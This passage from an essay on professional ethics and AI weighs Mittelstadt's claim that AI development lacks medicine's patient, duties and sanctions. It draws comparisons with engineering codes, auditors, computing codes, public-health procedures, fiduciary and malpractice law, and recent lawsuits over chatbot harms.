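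Mittelstadt notes that developers may never see the effects of their design choices, whereas doctors often see the results of their decisions. The loan model is an extreme case because nobody learns whether an applicant the bank refused would have repaid. The developers could therefore only estimate the figures of 400 and 250.

Humanity is the widest candidate, and OpenAI's 2018 charter names it as the beneficiary of the company's primary fiduciary duty. Humanity includes both the bank's shareholders and the applicants, and a duty to humanity doesn't rank either group above the other, so it is of little help with loans. The duty gives clearer guidance where almost everyone's interests coincide. Hardly anyone gains from a model that helps a terrorist spread a virus, so a developer who puts humanity first knows to prevent that. Humanity can therefore take the patient's place when the risk is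 a catastrophe.

### Engineers and the safety of the public

Engineers eventually gave up the rule that the client comes first. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2007) recounts that its first code covered dealings with clients and other engineers but did not mention a duty to the public. Its board did not adopt the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" until 1976. Schwartz (2017), in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, contrasts engineers, whose principal responsibility is to the public, with doctors and lawyers, who owe their primary obligation to a patient or client.

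The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) shows that a profession can rank its duties without having a patient, even when its members have employers. Engineers must act for each employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees", but the safety of the public ranks above that loyalty. If overruling an engineer's judgement endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If a client insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, the engineer must tell the proper authorities and withdraw.

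Luegenbiehl and Davis test the rule on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, unanimously recommended against launching the next morning. They feared that rubber seals called O-rings would fail in the cold. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with them until his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. He then approved the launch, and an O-ring failure killed all seven astronauts.

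Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that Lund broke a rule he had reason to want every engineer to keep, because a shared code makes it easier for each engineer to refuse a dangerous order. They describe a code as a contract between professionals that protects them from some consequences of competing with one another.

This suggests a reply to Mittelstadt's claim that decisions without a patient become competitive. Practitioners can share a rule even when the people their work affects want different things. Thiokol's interest in keeping its contract conflicted with the astronauts' interest in staying alive, but the engineers could still cooperate because they agreed on which interest came first.

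Practitioners must still decide what the rule's words mean. Davis (1998) writes in *Engineering and ethics* that many questions in the field concern how to interpret "public", "safety" and "paramount". The astronauts worked for Thiokol's client, so it was not obvious that they were part of the public. Luegenbiehl and Davis consider what "public" could mean. The rule is too weak if it means everyone, because a danger that threatened only children would not count, and too strong if it means anyone, because nobody could build a tunnel or an aeroplane without some risk to someone.

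One definition of the public is people whose lack of information, technical knowledge or time to deliberate leaves them vulnerable to what engineers do. By that definition, the astronauts were part of the public with regard to the O-rings, because nobody had told them about the danger, but not with regard to the ice on the boosters, which they knew about and could have refused to risk. Lund should have either refused to approve the launch or insisted that someone brief the crew and let them decide.

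This definition identifies the vulnerable party by exposure rather than by contract, and it fits loan applicants who don't know how a model scores them. But the remedies that would have protected the astronauts work less well for applicants. An applicant who learns the threshold still can't get the loan. Refusing to approve the model would help only if the bank's alternative were better, and both thresholds harm somebody. The engineers' rule is useful for forbidding work that is too dangerous, but it gives much less guidance on how to divide benefits and burdens once the work is safe enough.

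Engineers also rely on technical standards. A structural engineer can often look up how much load a beam must carry, and NSPE's code tells engineers to approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards. Some of the guidance that engineers seem to get from putting the public first probably comes from these standards. There was no such standard for the O-rings, and Thiokol had done almost no tests below 40°F. Many AI systems are more like the O-rings than the beam, because their developers have no settled measure of what counts as safe.

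Members of an occupation can also interpret the public interest to suit themselves. NSPE (2026) recounts that the society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, and the society deleted the ban. Critics of Mittelstadt's argument cannot dismiss this episode, because there was no patient to object that the rule mainly protected fees. But patients did not prevent the American Medical Association from excluding homeopaths in the name of good medicine, so having a patient does not reliably prevent self-serving interpretations either.

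### Auditors and the investors they never meet

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whom the auditor serves. During a routine tax inspection of the oil company Amerada Hess, the tax authority found $7,830 in questionable payments. It opened a criminal investigation and demanded the papers in which Amerada's auditor, Arthur Young, had assessed the weak points in the company's tax position. Amerada told Arthur Young not to comply.

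An appeals court protected the papers, partly by analogy with the protection given to a lawyer's working papers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the analogy. A lawyer must present the client's case in the best possible light, but an auditor who certifies public accounts owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public. The Court called this a "public watchdog" function and said it requires total independence from the client. The decision concerned the tax authority's access to the papers and did not itself give investors a right to sue.

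Investors are not much like a patient. Most never meet the auditor, and their interests conflict. A shareholder who is about to sell gains from flattering accounts, while the buyer loses. Auditors don't have to choose between them, because they only have to say whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances. This narrow task gives auditors much of the guidance that doctors get from having a patient.

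Some people who work on AI could have a task like this. An outside tester could report how many creditworthy applicants the bank would refuse at each threshold, without deciding whether the bank's interests or the applicants' should come first. The vendor's developers have to recommend a threshold, so they can't avoid that decision.

Auditing also shows that having a clear beneficiary can achieve little when someone else pays the professional. Levitt (2000), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reminded Congress that its 1930s laws had given independent auditors a special role that rested on trust. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* notes that courts simply assume auditors can act for outsiders. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had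 earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. It also moved the power to hire auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays them. The act required the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years and created a public board to inspect audit firms. These reforms did not change whom auditors were there to serve, which the Supreme Court had stated plainly in 1984. They tried to make it easier and safer for auditors to fulfill that duty. Enron is therefore better evidence for Mittelstadt's premise about sanctions than for his premise about a common aim.

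### The computing codes already put the public first

Mittelstadt writes that AI developers "do not commit to 'public service'" and that public interests do not take priority over commercial ones. This fairly describes what binds most developers, but computing associations had written that priority into their codes two decades earlier.

*Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, published in Communications of the ACM in 1999, presents the code that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society jointly adopted for software engineers and describes how it was drafted. An earlier version listed duties concerning the product first. The drafters put the public first in the final version because they wanted the order of the principles to match the order in which engineers should consider their obligations, and they called the duty to the public the "final arbiter in all decisions". Software engineers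 must act in the best interests of their client and employer, but only as far as the public interest allows. They may not promote interests adverse to an employer unless "a higher ethical concern" is at stake, and managers must not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. The IEEE Computer Society still publishes the code on its *Code of Ethics* page.

The general code for computing professionals, ACM (2018), likewise makes the public good "the paramount consideration". It calls for "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine-learning systems. If developers can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must either reassess them frequently as the system evolves or not deploy it. Michael Davis, who defines a profession by its moral ideal, served on the task forces for both codes, and both resemble attempts to state such an ideal for computing.

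These codes only partly help with the loan decision. One clause of the software engineering code tells engineers to "moderate" the interests of the employer, the client and the users with the public good. This sounds more like balancing interests than ranking them, so either threshold could satisfy it. The preamble adds that engineers should analyse how their decisions affect "the least empowered", which favours the applicants over the bank. The ACM's code goes further by giving "increased attention and priority" to the needs of the less advantaged when the interests of groups conflict.

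That clause does set a priority, and it probably favours threshold B when applicants' interests conflict with those of a profitable bank. It is less clear which threshold the clause favours when applicants' interests conflict with each other. People who would default are probably poorer on average than people who would repay, so a developer might invoke the same clause to protect those who would default from debt, and choose A.

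The rule works better in a hypothetical teaching case from the ACM's booklet. A company called Rogue Services hosts websites for a few honest retailers and for many criminals who send spam and spread malicious software, and it refuses every request to stop. A group of security experts writes a self-spreading program to destroy the criminal services. The booklet lists everyone the attack would affect, including the honest retailers, and concludes that the attack is consistent with the public good. But it holds the experts responsible for confining the damage to Rogue's systems and for taking extra precautions to protect the retailers' data. The rule gives a definite answer, with conditions, even though the public has no single representative. It helps that one side consists of criminals, whereas everyone in the loan example is pursuing a legitimate interest.

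Backing from a code may matter to an individual developer even when the code leaves the hardest choices open. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* quotes a young programmer who reacted to the new ACM code by saying, "Now I know what to tell my boss". Luegenbiehl and Davis would hope for this reaction, but it is one remark in an article promoting the code, and a study that Mittelstadt cites found that the ACM's code had little effect on software engineers' daily decisions. Developers have a written rule that puts someone first, but not one that their employers have to respect.

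### Doctors who serve more than one person

Medicine does not always put the individual patient first. A doctor who enrols patients in a randomised trial lets their treatment be assigned at random, mainly to benefit future patients. The usual justification is equipoise, which means that experts disagree about which treatment is better, so no participant is knowingly given the worse one. But trials often add blood tests or biopsies that do not benefit the participant. The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in 2003 that research is a different activity from treatment and that the ethics of treatment should not govern it.

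The history of research ethics poses a problem for Mittelstadt's second premise. From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the United States Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in about 400 Black men in Alabama and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. Mittelstadt himself describes how this study and other abuses led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974, which was followed by the Belmont Report on research ethics and then principlism. The men had doctors whose profession's stated aim was the patient's health. Reformers turned to explicit principles partly because that aim had failed to protect people once doctors had another goal.

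In research, those principles became usable because committees review the risks of each study before it starts and participants decide whether to accept them, not because of a rule that the participant's health always comes first. Mittelstadt could fairly answer that trial participants are still identifiable and can refuse, and that the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement on research, forbids researchers to put new knowledge above participants' rights and interests. A loan applicant usually has neither protection. Even so, research supports a weaker claim than his, that principles need some way to settle conflicts between people and that medicine has more than one.

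Triage is harder still, because every candidate for treatment is a patient. If two people need the last ventilator, doctors can't choose between them by following a rule that the patient comes first. New York State's 2015 guidelines for a severe influenza pandemic gave this decision to a triage officer or committee that was not treating either patient, so that the treating doctor could remain loyal to one patient while someone else compared the two.

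AI developers more often resemble the triage officer than the treating doctor. Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, cites an algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. Everyone the algorithm scored was a patient, and the hospitals using such tools had doctors with fiduciary duties, but neither fact showed its designers how to measure need fairly across thousands of people.

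### Fair procedures in public health

Rune Nyrup, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks that people who want to guide digital technology should pay closer attention to public health ethics, another branch of medical ethics. He thinks the four principles still help to spell out the values at stake. But public health measures, unlike the treatment of individuals, affect whole populations, and institutions rather than single doctors usually decide on them. Many AI systems share both features. A hospital adopts a diagnostic tool for all its patients at once, and the designers of a health chatbot make choices that no one can revisit in a single consultation.

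Doctors usually resolve a conflict between values through informed consent. They explain the options, and the patient decides which risks are worth taking. Nyrup points out that this works only when the trade-off is between values held by one patient. His example is Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Some governments wanted to store the data centrally, where it could also help research, but security experts feared privacy breaches. People could not each choose their own balance, because the apps needed enough users to work. Once enough people share their data, an algorithm may also be able to infer private facts about those who refused.

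Mittelstadt's account leaves out that a patient in a clinic is both the person whose interests come first and the person the doctor can ask. The hip patient can say that he would accept a serious risk for the chance to walk to the shops. A developer can put the public first, but the public cannot give one answer about what it would accept. That may explain why the principles are much easier to use in a clinic than elsewhere.

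If everyone had a veto, one stubborn person could deprive the rest of large benefits. Nyrup thinks a simple majority vote is no better, because minorities can have good reasons that the majority does not share. For example, during the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, gay activists at first resisted reporting infections by name because a leak could expose people to much worse discrimination than a leak about another disease would.

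Nyrup turns instead to accountability for reasonableness, a theory that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for rationing health care. It separates whether a decision is right from whether it is legitimate, meaning that people should accept the authority of whoever made it. For example, someone can accept a not-guilty verdict from a fair trial while believing that the defendant is guilty. A dictator who sends food to famine victims does the right thing without legitimate authority.

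Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for a legitimate decision. In the loan example, publicity would require the bank and the vendor to disclose their reasons for the threshold. Relevance would require reasons that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the decision if they were looking for terms they could justify to each other. The risk of default would qualify, but a manager's bonus would not. Revision and appeals would mean that refused applicants could challenge the decision and that new evidence could reopen the choice of threshold. Enforcement would require a regulator or a voluntary scheme to ensure that the other three conditions are met.

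The procedure might lead to A, B or something in between. Nyrup regards this flexibility as an advantage. People are unlikely to agree on a general ranking of values precise enough to settle hard cases, but they may agree on how to decide each case. If this is right, developers need neither a patient nor a fixed priority rule.

The procedure probably doesn't escape Mittelstadt's problem completely, because people can disagree about what counts as "fair-minded" or "relevant". The bank will say that profit is a relevant reason, and applicants may accept that the bank must cover its losses but not that it needs another $200,000. A vote can end the disagreement, but then it matters a great deal who sits on the committee. Public-health ethicists have seen this danger, and some have proposed further conditions to include everyone affected and offset differences in knowledge and power. Companies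 also have reasons to resist publicity, since a rival could copy the method and applicants could learn to manipulate their scores.

Committees are also slow. A committee can take a month to decide on a loan threshold, but developers make many smaller choices every week about data, tests and default settings, and they need something they can apply alone. A rule that the public comes first is rough but suitable for this, and developers can also use it to decide which choices are serious enough to take to a committee.

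The two approaches are compatible, and the computing codes already contain parts of both. Under the software engineering code, significant trade-offs should be clear to the employer and client and open to consideration by users and the public, which is close to the publicity condition. Under the ACM's code, fairness requires some way to redress grievances, which is a form of appeal. Enforcement is the condition most clearly missing, because neither association can make an AI company do these things.

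### Principles and professional culture

All these arguments assume that a principle is useful only if it helps people choose an action. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on AI governance, rejected that assumption in a 2022 reply to Mittelstadt. She agreed that turning broad principles into specific rules is slow and contentious, but argued that principles also serve to shape a profession's culture.

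"Do no harm" gives doctors almost no guidance on assisted suicide or a painful course of treatment, and few doctors need to be told not to hurt patients deliberately. Seger thinks medical schools repeat it because it affects how doctors see a problem and which solutions they consider. It also sets a norm, so a doctor who openly disregarded it would risk ridicule and exclusion. A new principle can even change a profession's culture, as when respect for autonomy helped to displace the attitude that the doctor knows best. Seger suggests that fairness and transparency could similarly change the culture of the technology industry, which mainly prizes efficiency, optimisation and scale.

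She adds that culture affects how well rules work. A doctor who believes in patients' autonomy will check that they understand a procedure, while one who does not will only get the signature. Developers who have to complete a risk assessment could differ in the same way.

A principle can improve a decision without settling whose interests come first. In the loan example, a developer who has absorbed the principle of fairness still can't derive B from it, but is more likely to ask how many creditworthy people the model refuses. A team that thinks only about profit might never calculate the figure of 400. Having seen it, the developers might look for better data that would reduce mistaken refusals without costing the bank anything.

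Seger's argument is plausible, but she supports it mostly with examples from medicine, which already had patients, licensing and a strong professional community. The change from "doctor knows best" to informed consent also had other causes, including court rulings that made doctors liable for failing to disclose risks. Norms also depend on people whose disapproval matters. A doctor shunned by colleagues loses referrals and standing, whereas a developer can join a company with a different culture. Like Mittelstadt, Seger does not claim that culture is sufficient, and recommends principles as a supplement to outside regulation.

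### A patient, a priority rule or a fair procedure

What AI development lacks depends on the decision. When a chatbot advises one person on health, debt or the law, that person can take the patient's place, and a duty of loyalty could guide developers much as it guides doctors. Mittelstadt's second premise is most convincing in such cases.

A priority rule is enough to tell developers what to do when a system could seriously injure people who never agreed to the risk. Such a rule was enough for Thiokol's engineers, who had no patient but knew that the crew's safety came before the contract, and said so. Their advice failed because a manager could overrule it.

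Many AI systems, however, divide loans, jobs, medical attention or police scrutiny among large numbers of people. These decisions have no single patient to serve, and putting the public first does not settle which members of the public should gain. They need a fair procedure, along with a priority rule to keep them from defaulting to whatever is most profitable for the deployer.

The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Principles guide decisions when practitioners have an accepted way of settling whose interests prevail, and having a single patient is the simplest. Reformers should ask for laws that require a company to publish its reasons, hear appeals and let its engineers refuse work, since no law can turn the public into a single patient. How effective these requirements are depends on the body that enforces them.

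## How courts and licensing boards enforce professional duties

Mittelstadt's third premise is that sanctions and self-governance hold doctors to their duty to patients. His fourth is that AI development has no equivalent common aim, duty or sanctions. Disciplinary records and case law support the third premise less firmly than his argument requires. The fourth is mostly right about individual developers, but judges have started to let injured users and their families sue AI companies.

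### When a fiduciary duty arises

Courts usually look for three conditions before treating someone as a fiduciary: the person has discretion over another's affairs, would harm the other by misusing it, and has undertaken to act for the other's benefit. Expertise alone is not enough. Trustees, lawyers and company directors meet these conditions so regularly that courts treat them as fiduciaries automatically. In other relationships, the claimant has to prove that the conditions are met.

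Once a fiduciary duty exists, courts enforce it strictly. In *Keech v. Sandford* (1726), an English trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself. The Lord Chancellor ordered him to transfer the lease to the child and pay over the profits, although nobody had proved fraud and the child could not have obtained the lease. He reasoned that trustees who could keep such leases would have little reason to press landlords to renew them for children.

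A fiduciary may not make such profits or have conflicts of interest without the beneficiary's informed consent. This rule applies even if the beneficiary loses nothing, whereas a claimant in negligence must prove an injury. A patient whose doctor took a secret commission for prescribing a drug that worked would have no negligence claim, but might have a fiduciary one.

In the loan example, the vendor's developers have discretion that affects the applicants, who are vulnerable to it. But neither the developers nor the bank has undertaken to act for the applicants, and everyone knows a bank lends for its own profit, so a court would be unlikely to find a fiduciary duty. The case for a duty is stronger when a chatbot offers someone personal advice about debt, because the offer might count as an undertaking.

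### Doctors as fiduciaries in Canada and Australia

Courts disagree about whether doctors are fiduciaries. In New Brunswick, Elizabeth McInerney told her new patient, Margaret MacDonald, to stop taking thyroid pills that earlier doctors had prescribed. MacDonald began to worry about her past care and asked for her complete file. McInerney handed over her own notes but not the other doctors' reports, which she regarded as their property. In *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a doctor holds the information in a patient's file as a fiduciary and must normally let the patient see all of it.

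Australia's High Court rejected this reasoning in *Breen v. Williams* (1996). Julie Breen, who had silicone breast implants, wanted a surgeon's records of her treatment to use in a lawsuit against the manufacturer. The judges unanimously found that she had no right to them. Several accepted that a doctor might owe narrow fiduciary duties, such as not profiting secretly from a patient. But Australian fiduciary law only forbids disloyalty, and does not require a doctor to take positive steps for the patient's benefit. Parliament later passed a law giving patients access to their records.

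According to *Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020), judges in the United States began treating professionals as fiduciaries fairly recently, and the scope of this treatment is poorly defined. A well-known example is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). John Moore's doctor had developed a valuable cell line from Moore's cancerous spleen without telling him. California's Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any research or financial interest that might affect their medical judgement.

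Mittelstadt's comparison of medicine and AI therefore depends partly on the country. Australian doctors still need a licence, face negligence suits and follow codes that put patients first. If principles guide them about as well as they guide Canadian doctors, a broad fiduciary duty cannot explain why principles work better in medicine than in AI. The country also matters for AI companies, because a duty of the Australian kind would stop a company from taking secret payments to recommend a drug but would not require its chatbot to give good advice.

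### One complaint against a doctor

Suppose a man tells his doctor that his calf is swollen and he is short of breath. The doctor advises rest. Three days later the man collapses with a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks the arteries of the lungs. He survives and wants to complain.

A patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis can complain to the state medical board for free. The board's staff obtain the records and ask another doctor to review them. If the reviewer finds serious fault, the board can bring charges, which the doctor may contest at a hearing and then in court. The board can reprimand the doctor or restrict, suspend or revoke the licence, but it can't compensate the patient. One missed diagnosis will rarely end a doctor's career; in California, for example, the board has to show gross negligence, repeated negligence or incompetence.

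Boards also fail to act in more serious cases. In 2011 the consumer group Public Citizen examined the records of 10,672 American doctors whose hospitals had, since 1990, revoked or restricted their right to treat patients there. State boards had taken no action against 55% of them.

The man can also sue for malpractice. In most negligence cases, jurors decide whether the defendant acted as a reasonable person would. Communications of the ACM's *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* gives the example of a home inspector who follows the industry's standard checklist. The jury may still find the inspector careless because the checklist was inadequate. In a malpractice case, jurors usually apply the customary standard of care instead, and ask only whether the doctor followed accepted practice. The man should therefore win if competent doctors would have sent him for a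 scan, but lose if many of them would also have advised rest, even if the jury thinks that practice foolish.

A patient suing a doctor for malpractice will normally need an expert witness to say what accepted practice is, unless the mistake is as obvious as leaving a sponge inside the patient. Where doctors belong to different schools of thought, a doctor meets the standard of care by following a respectable minority. Courts have occasionally set a higher standard than the profession's own. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although the profession did not customarily test people that young. Most states declined to follow the decision.

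Localio and colleagues (1991) reviewed New York hospital records and found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. When patients win, the doctor's insurer usually pays.

Finally, the man can complain to the hospital that employs the doctor. The hospital can require more training, restrict what the doctor does there or dismiss the doctor, and it can act faster than a board or a court. American hospitals must report long restrictions to a national database that other hospitals check before they hire. But hospitals have their own interests, and EmCare dismissed Brovont, who was trying to protect patients.

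Boards and courts impose sanctions too rarely for their frequency to explain most of doctors' good conduct. Sanctions may still deter misconduct, since losing a licence ends a career and even a small chance of that is frightening. The record also partly supports the sceptics' prediction that professions rarely discipline their own members. Mittelstadt's third premise is defensible mainly as a claim about the threat of punishment, or about sanctions combined with training and colleagues' disapproval.

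Choi also sees a tension between the customary standard and the fiduciary duty, which lawyers usually assume support each other. Under the customary standard, courts defer to the profession's own habits, while a fiduciary duty allows outsiders to demand something better. In a comparison of informed consent law that Choi cites, 23 states let medical custom determine which risks a doctor had to disclose, while 25 states and the District of Columbia asked what a reasonable patient would want to know. Patients won 27% of their claims under the patient-based rule and 17% under the custom-based one. Self-governance can therefore conflict with loyalty to the patient, although Mittelstadt counts both among medicine's strengths.

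### The same complaint against an AI developer

In a very similar complaint, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He says this led him to delay seeking care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. No court has ruled on whether he is right.

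No licensing board could hear a complaint against the people who trained an AI model. Choi found in 2020 that no American state required software developers to hold a licence, and that nobody had the power to stop a person from writing and distributing software. A national engineering council offered a licensing exam in software engineering from 2013, but only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. In 2018 the council announced that it would drop the exam the following year.

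Expulsion from the ACM or the IEEE would not stop the developers from working either, because employers don't require membership and customers seldom know who wrote the software they use. The American Medical Association has the same limitation. A doctor it expelled could keep practising, because state boards issue medical licences.

Even a board might not know whom to punish. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, observes that the threat of discipline can lead a human professional to follow the standard but is unlikely to influence an AI system. The board could discipline the programmers instead, but this makes less sense the more the system's behaviour comes from machine learning rather than from anything they wrote. Hundreds of people may have worked on the model, and perhaps none of them chose the answer the pastor received. Where a licensed doctor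 supervises the system, the board can at least discipline the doctor.

State attorneys general are the nearest substitute for a licensing board, because they can act for the public without waiting for a victim to sue. In October 2026, eight of them filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had already sued the company by June (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Such suits can cost a company money or force it to change a product, but they don't stop an individual developer from working.

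The pastor's own lawsuit is also against the company. Employers are generally liable for employees' negligence at work and have more money, so claimants rarely have much reason to sue an engineer. A complaint to the developer's employer would go to the same company that decided to release the product. The company may discipline an engineer for making a mistake, but it is unlikely to discipline one for building what it asked for.

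### Whom directors and employees serve

In American corporate law, directors and senior officers owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. Ordinary employees owe loyalty to their employer. They may not take bribes, sell its secrets or compete with it while they work there, but they have no separate duty to maximise shareholders' returns. The common claim that AI developers owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders is therefore a simplification.

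Directors also have more freedom than the simplification suggests, because courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. A board that delays a model because a disaster would damage the company is well within its powers. Directors of public benefit corporations, a form that some AI companies have adopted, must also weigh a stated public purpose.

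The directors' duty can even support safety indirectly. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders accused the company's directors of failing to oversee aircraft safety. A Delaware judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2021, and the parties settled it for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The passengers' families had to bring their own claims because the directors owed their duty to the company.

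An employee's duty of loyalty does not require obeying illegal orders. A developer who refuses to work on a lawful release because they think it is dangerous has less protection. The refusal may not breach any duty, but in most of the United States the company can dismiss the developer for it. Mittelstadt is therefore right that developers, unlike doctors, have no duty that outranks loyalty to their employer, though shareholders are not the reason.

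### Why computer malpractice claims usually fail

Customers have tried since the 1970s to sue software suppliers for malpractice, which could help them overcome two obstacles. Suppliers' contracts often exclude liability, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in ordinary negligence claims. Neither obstacle usually defeats a claim against a doctor or lawyer.

In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to create "a new tort called 'computer malpractice'" because technical complexity and importance to business were not enough to justify greater liability. The leading case, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), concerned a billing and accounting system that the supplier failed to deliver. The judge said that "a profession is not a business" and listed what distinguishes a profession, including long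 formal training, a licence, a demanding code, discipline for breaking it and a duty to put social responsibility before money. Software developers lacked most of these features.

According to Communications of the ACM, every court to consider the question has refused to treat software developers as professionals, but Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, lists three exceptions. In 1986, an Indiana court compared a customer who orders custom software to a patient seeking treatment, rather than someone "buying seed corn, soap, or cam shafts". In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), a federal appeals court held a computer consultant to a professional standard of care. In 2002, a Delaware court found that a claim of this kind could succeed under Tennessee law. Kaner (1996) counted between one and five successful American suits by that date, depending on how computer malpractice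 is defined.

Later judges have mostly found reasons not to follow these exceptions. In *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014), a federal court in Minnesota noted that the consultants in *Diversified Graphics* worked for an accounting firm, and that the law already treated accountants as professionals. Tobey, a lawyer who also trained as a doctor, thinks this misreads the case, because the appeals court had relied on the consultants' "superior knowledge and expertise in the area of computer systems". Tobey adds that the distinction may soon matter less. If software takes over a doctor's diagnosis, its developers will be doing professional work in the sense the Minnesota court required, and judges looking for a human to hold responsible may choose them.

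Tobey's prediction is plausible, but part of his evidence no longer supports it. He cited the software engineering exam as a sign that the field was becoming a profession, but the council abandoned the exam soon afterwards.

A win for the customers in these cases would also have done little for the people AI systems affect most. Staten Island Hospital and Monsanto were businesses complaining about software they had ordered, so they correspond to the bank in the loan example. A malpractice rule that protected them would not automatically have given the refused applicants a claim.

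### Choi's three tests

Choi thinks judges have borrowed the wrong criteria. Lists like the one in *Hospital Computer Systems* descend from early sociologists' lists of traits, which American medicine did not yet fit when courts first applied the malpractice rule to it. Choi argues that doctors get special treatment because of the nature of their work. Patients die and clients lose cases even when the professional is competent, so jurors can easily blame someone who did nothing wrong. He proposes three tests for a legal profession:

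1. Its members cannot avoid subjective judgement, because the field is an inexact art rather than a precise science.
2. Those judgements carry a high risk of bad outcomes.
3. The occupation performs a vital social function.

Choi concluded in 2020 that software developers pass all three tests. Electricians fail the first because they largely agree on safe practice. Barbers fail the second because they don't normally injure their customers, and tiger keepers fail the third because society could do without them.

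Choi was less sure about AI developers in *AI Malpractice* (2024). They choose a network's structure and training settings partly by trial and error, but training then produces the model automatically. They can also measure a model's errors more easily than those of conventional software, so experts may come to agree on standards. Choi thought that AI work still passed the first test for now. It passed the second more clearly, because a model only approximates the world and even competent developers will produce harmful mistakes.

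The third test was the obstacle, because people suffer acutely without doctors or lawyers, while Choi saw AI as mostly an enhancement of existing services. He compared it to early aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, classed flying as ultrahazardous, partly because air travel was not yet common or essential. Aircraft operators therefore faced strict liability, meaning they had to pay for the harm they caused even if they had been careful. Choi favoured the same rule for AI in the short term. Whoever creates a risk normally pays for the resulting harm, and he saw no reason to exempt a service that might be "merely profitable". He expected courts to eventually use the malpractice standard where experts must exercise judgement and ordinary negligence where they agree on what is safe.

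AI has quickly become common since he wrote, which weakens the comparison with the aeroplanes of 1938. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites an April 2025 Pew survey in which one in three American adults had used a chatbot. Whether AI is vital depends on the use. A hospital that relies on a model to read scans overnight might have to delay treatment without it, while most people could give up a companion chatbot more easily than a doctor. Courts could reasonably find that only some AI services pass the third test.

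Chatbots may also pass the first test more easily than the systems Choi mainly described. He acknowledged that the new material generative models produce is much harder to test than a prediction. Developers can measure how often a model misreads a scan, but they have no settled measure of how it should answer someone who hints at suicide.

Passing all three tests would give AI developers professional status, which would protect them in one respect, because jurors would have to judge them by the industry's own customs. If most companies released models with known faults and fixed them later, a jury could not call that practice careless, whereas under strict liability the company would have to pay damages. This protection may surprise reformers who want professional status for developers because they expect it to bring stricter duties.

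Choi sees a benefit that could outweigh this. A code of ethics has little influence in court when it covers an ordinary occupation, because jurors can find conduct unreasonable even if the code permits it. If courts recognised developers as a profession, custom would decide the case, so a code that developers really followed would shape what the law demands of them. Choi therefore thinks that legal recognition has to come before codes can gain force, whereas computing associations hope that better codes will earn them professional status. The benefit depends on developers following the code, and Mittelstadt doubts that they will.

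### What courts have decided about chatbots

The most important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a Florida teenager who died by suicide after using the chatbot app Character.AI. The company argued that the complaint "has not alleged a cognizable legal duty" (quoted in George Mason University, 2026). On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025).

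According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This matters because strict liability for defects traditionally applies to products rather than services. She also said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the output is protected speech, which would probably defeat most such claims.

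The ruling also kept the company's two founders in the case because of their personal involvement in the product, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented the plaintiff. The court decided that it had jurisdiction over them, not that they had done wrong. Founders who run a company also have far more control than most of its engineers.

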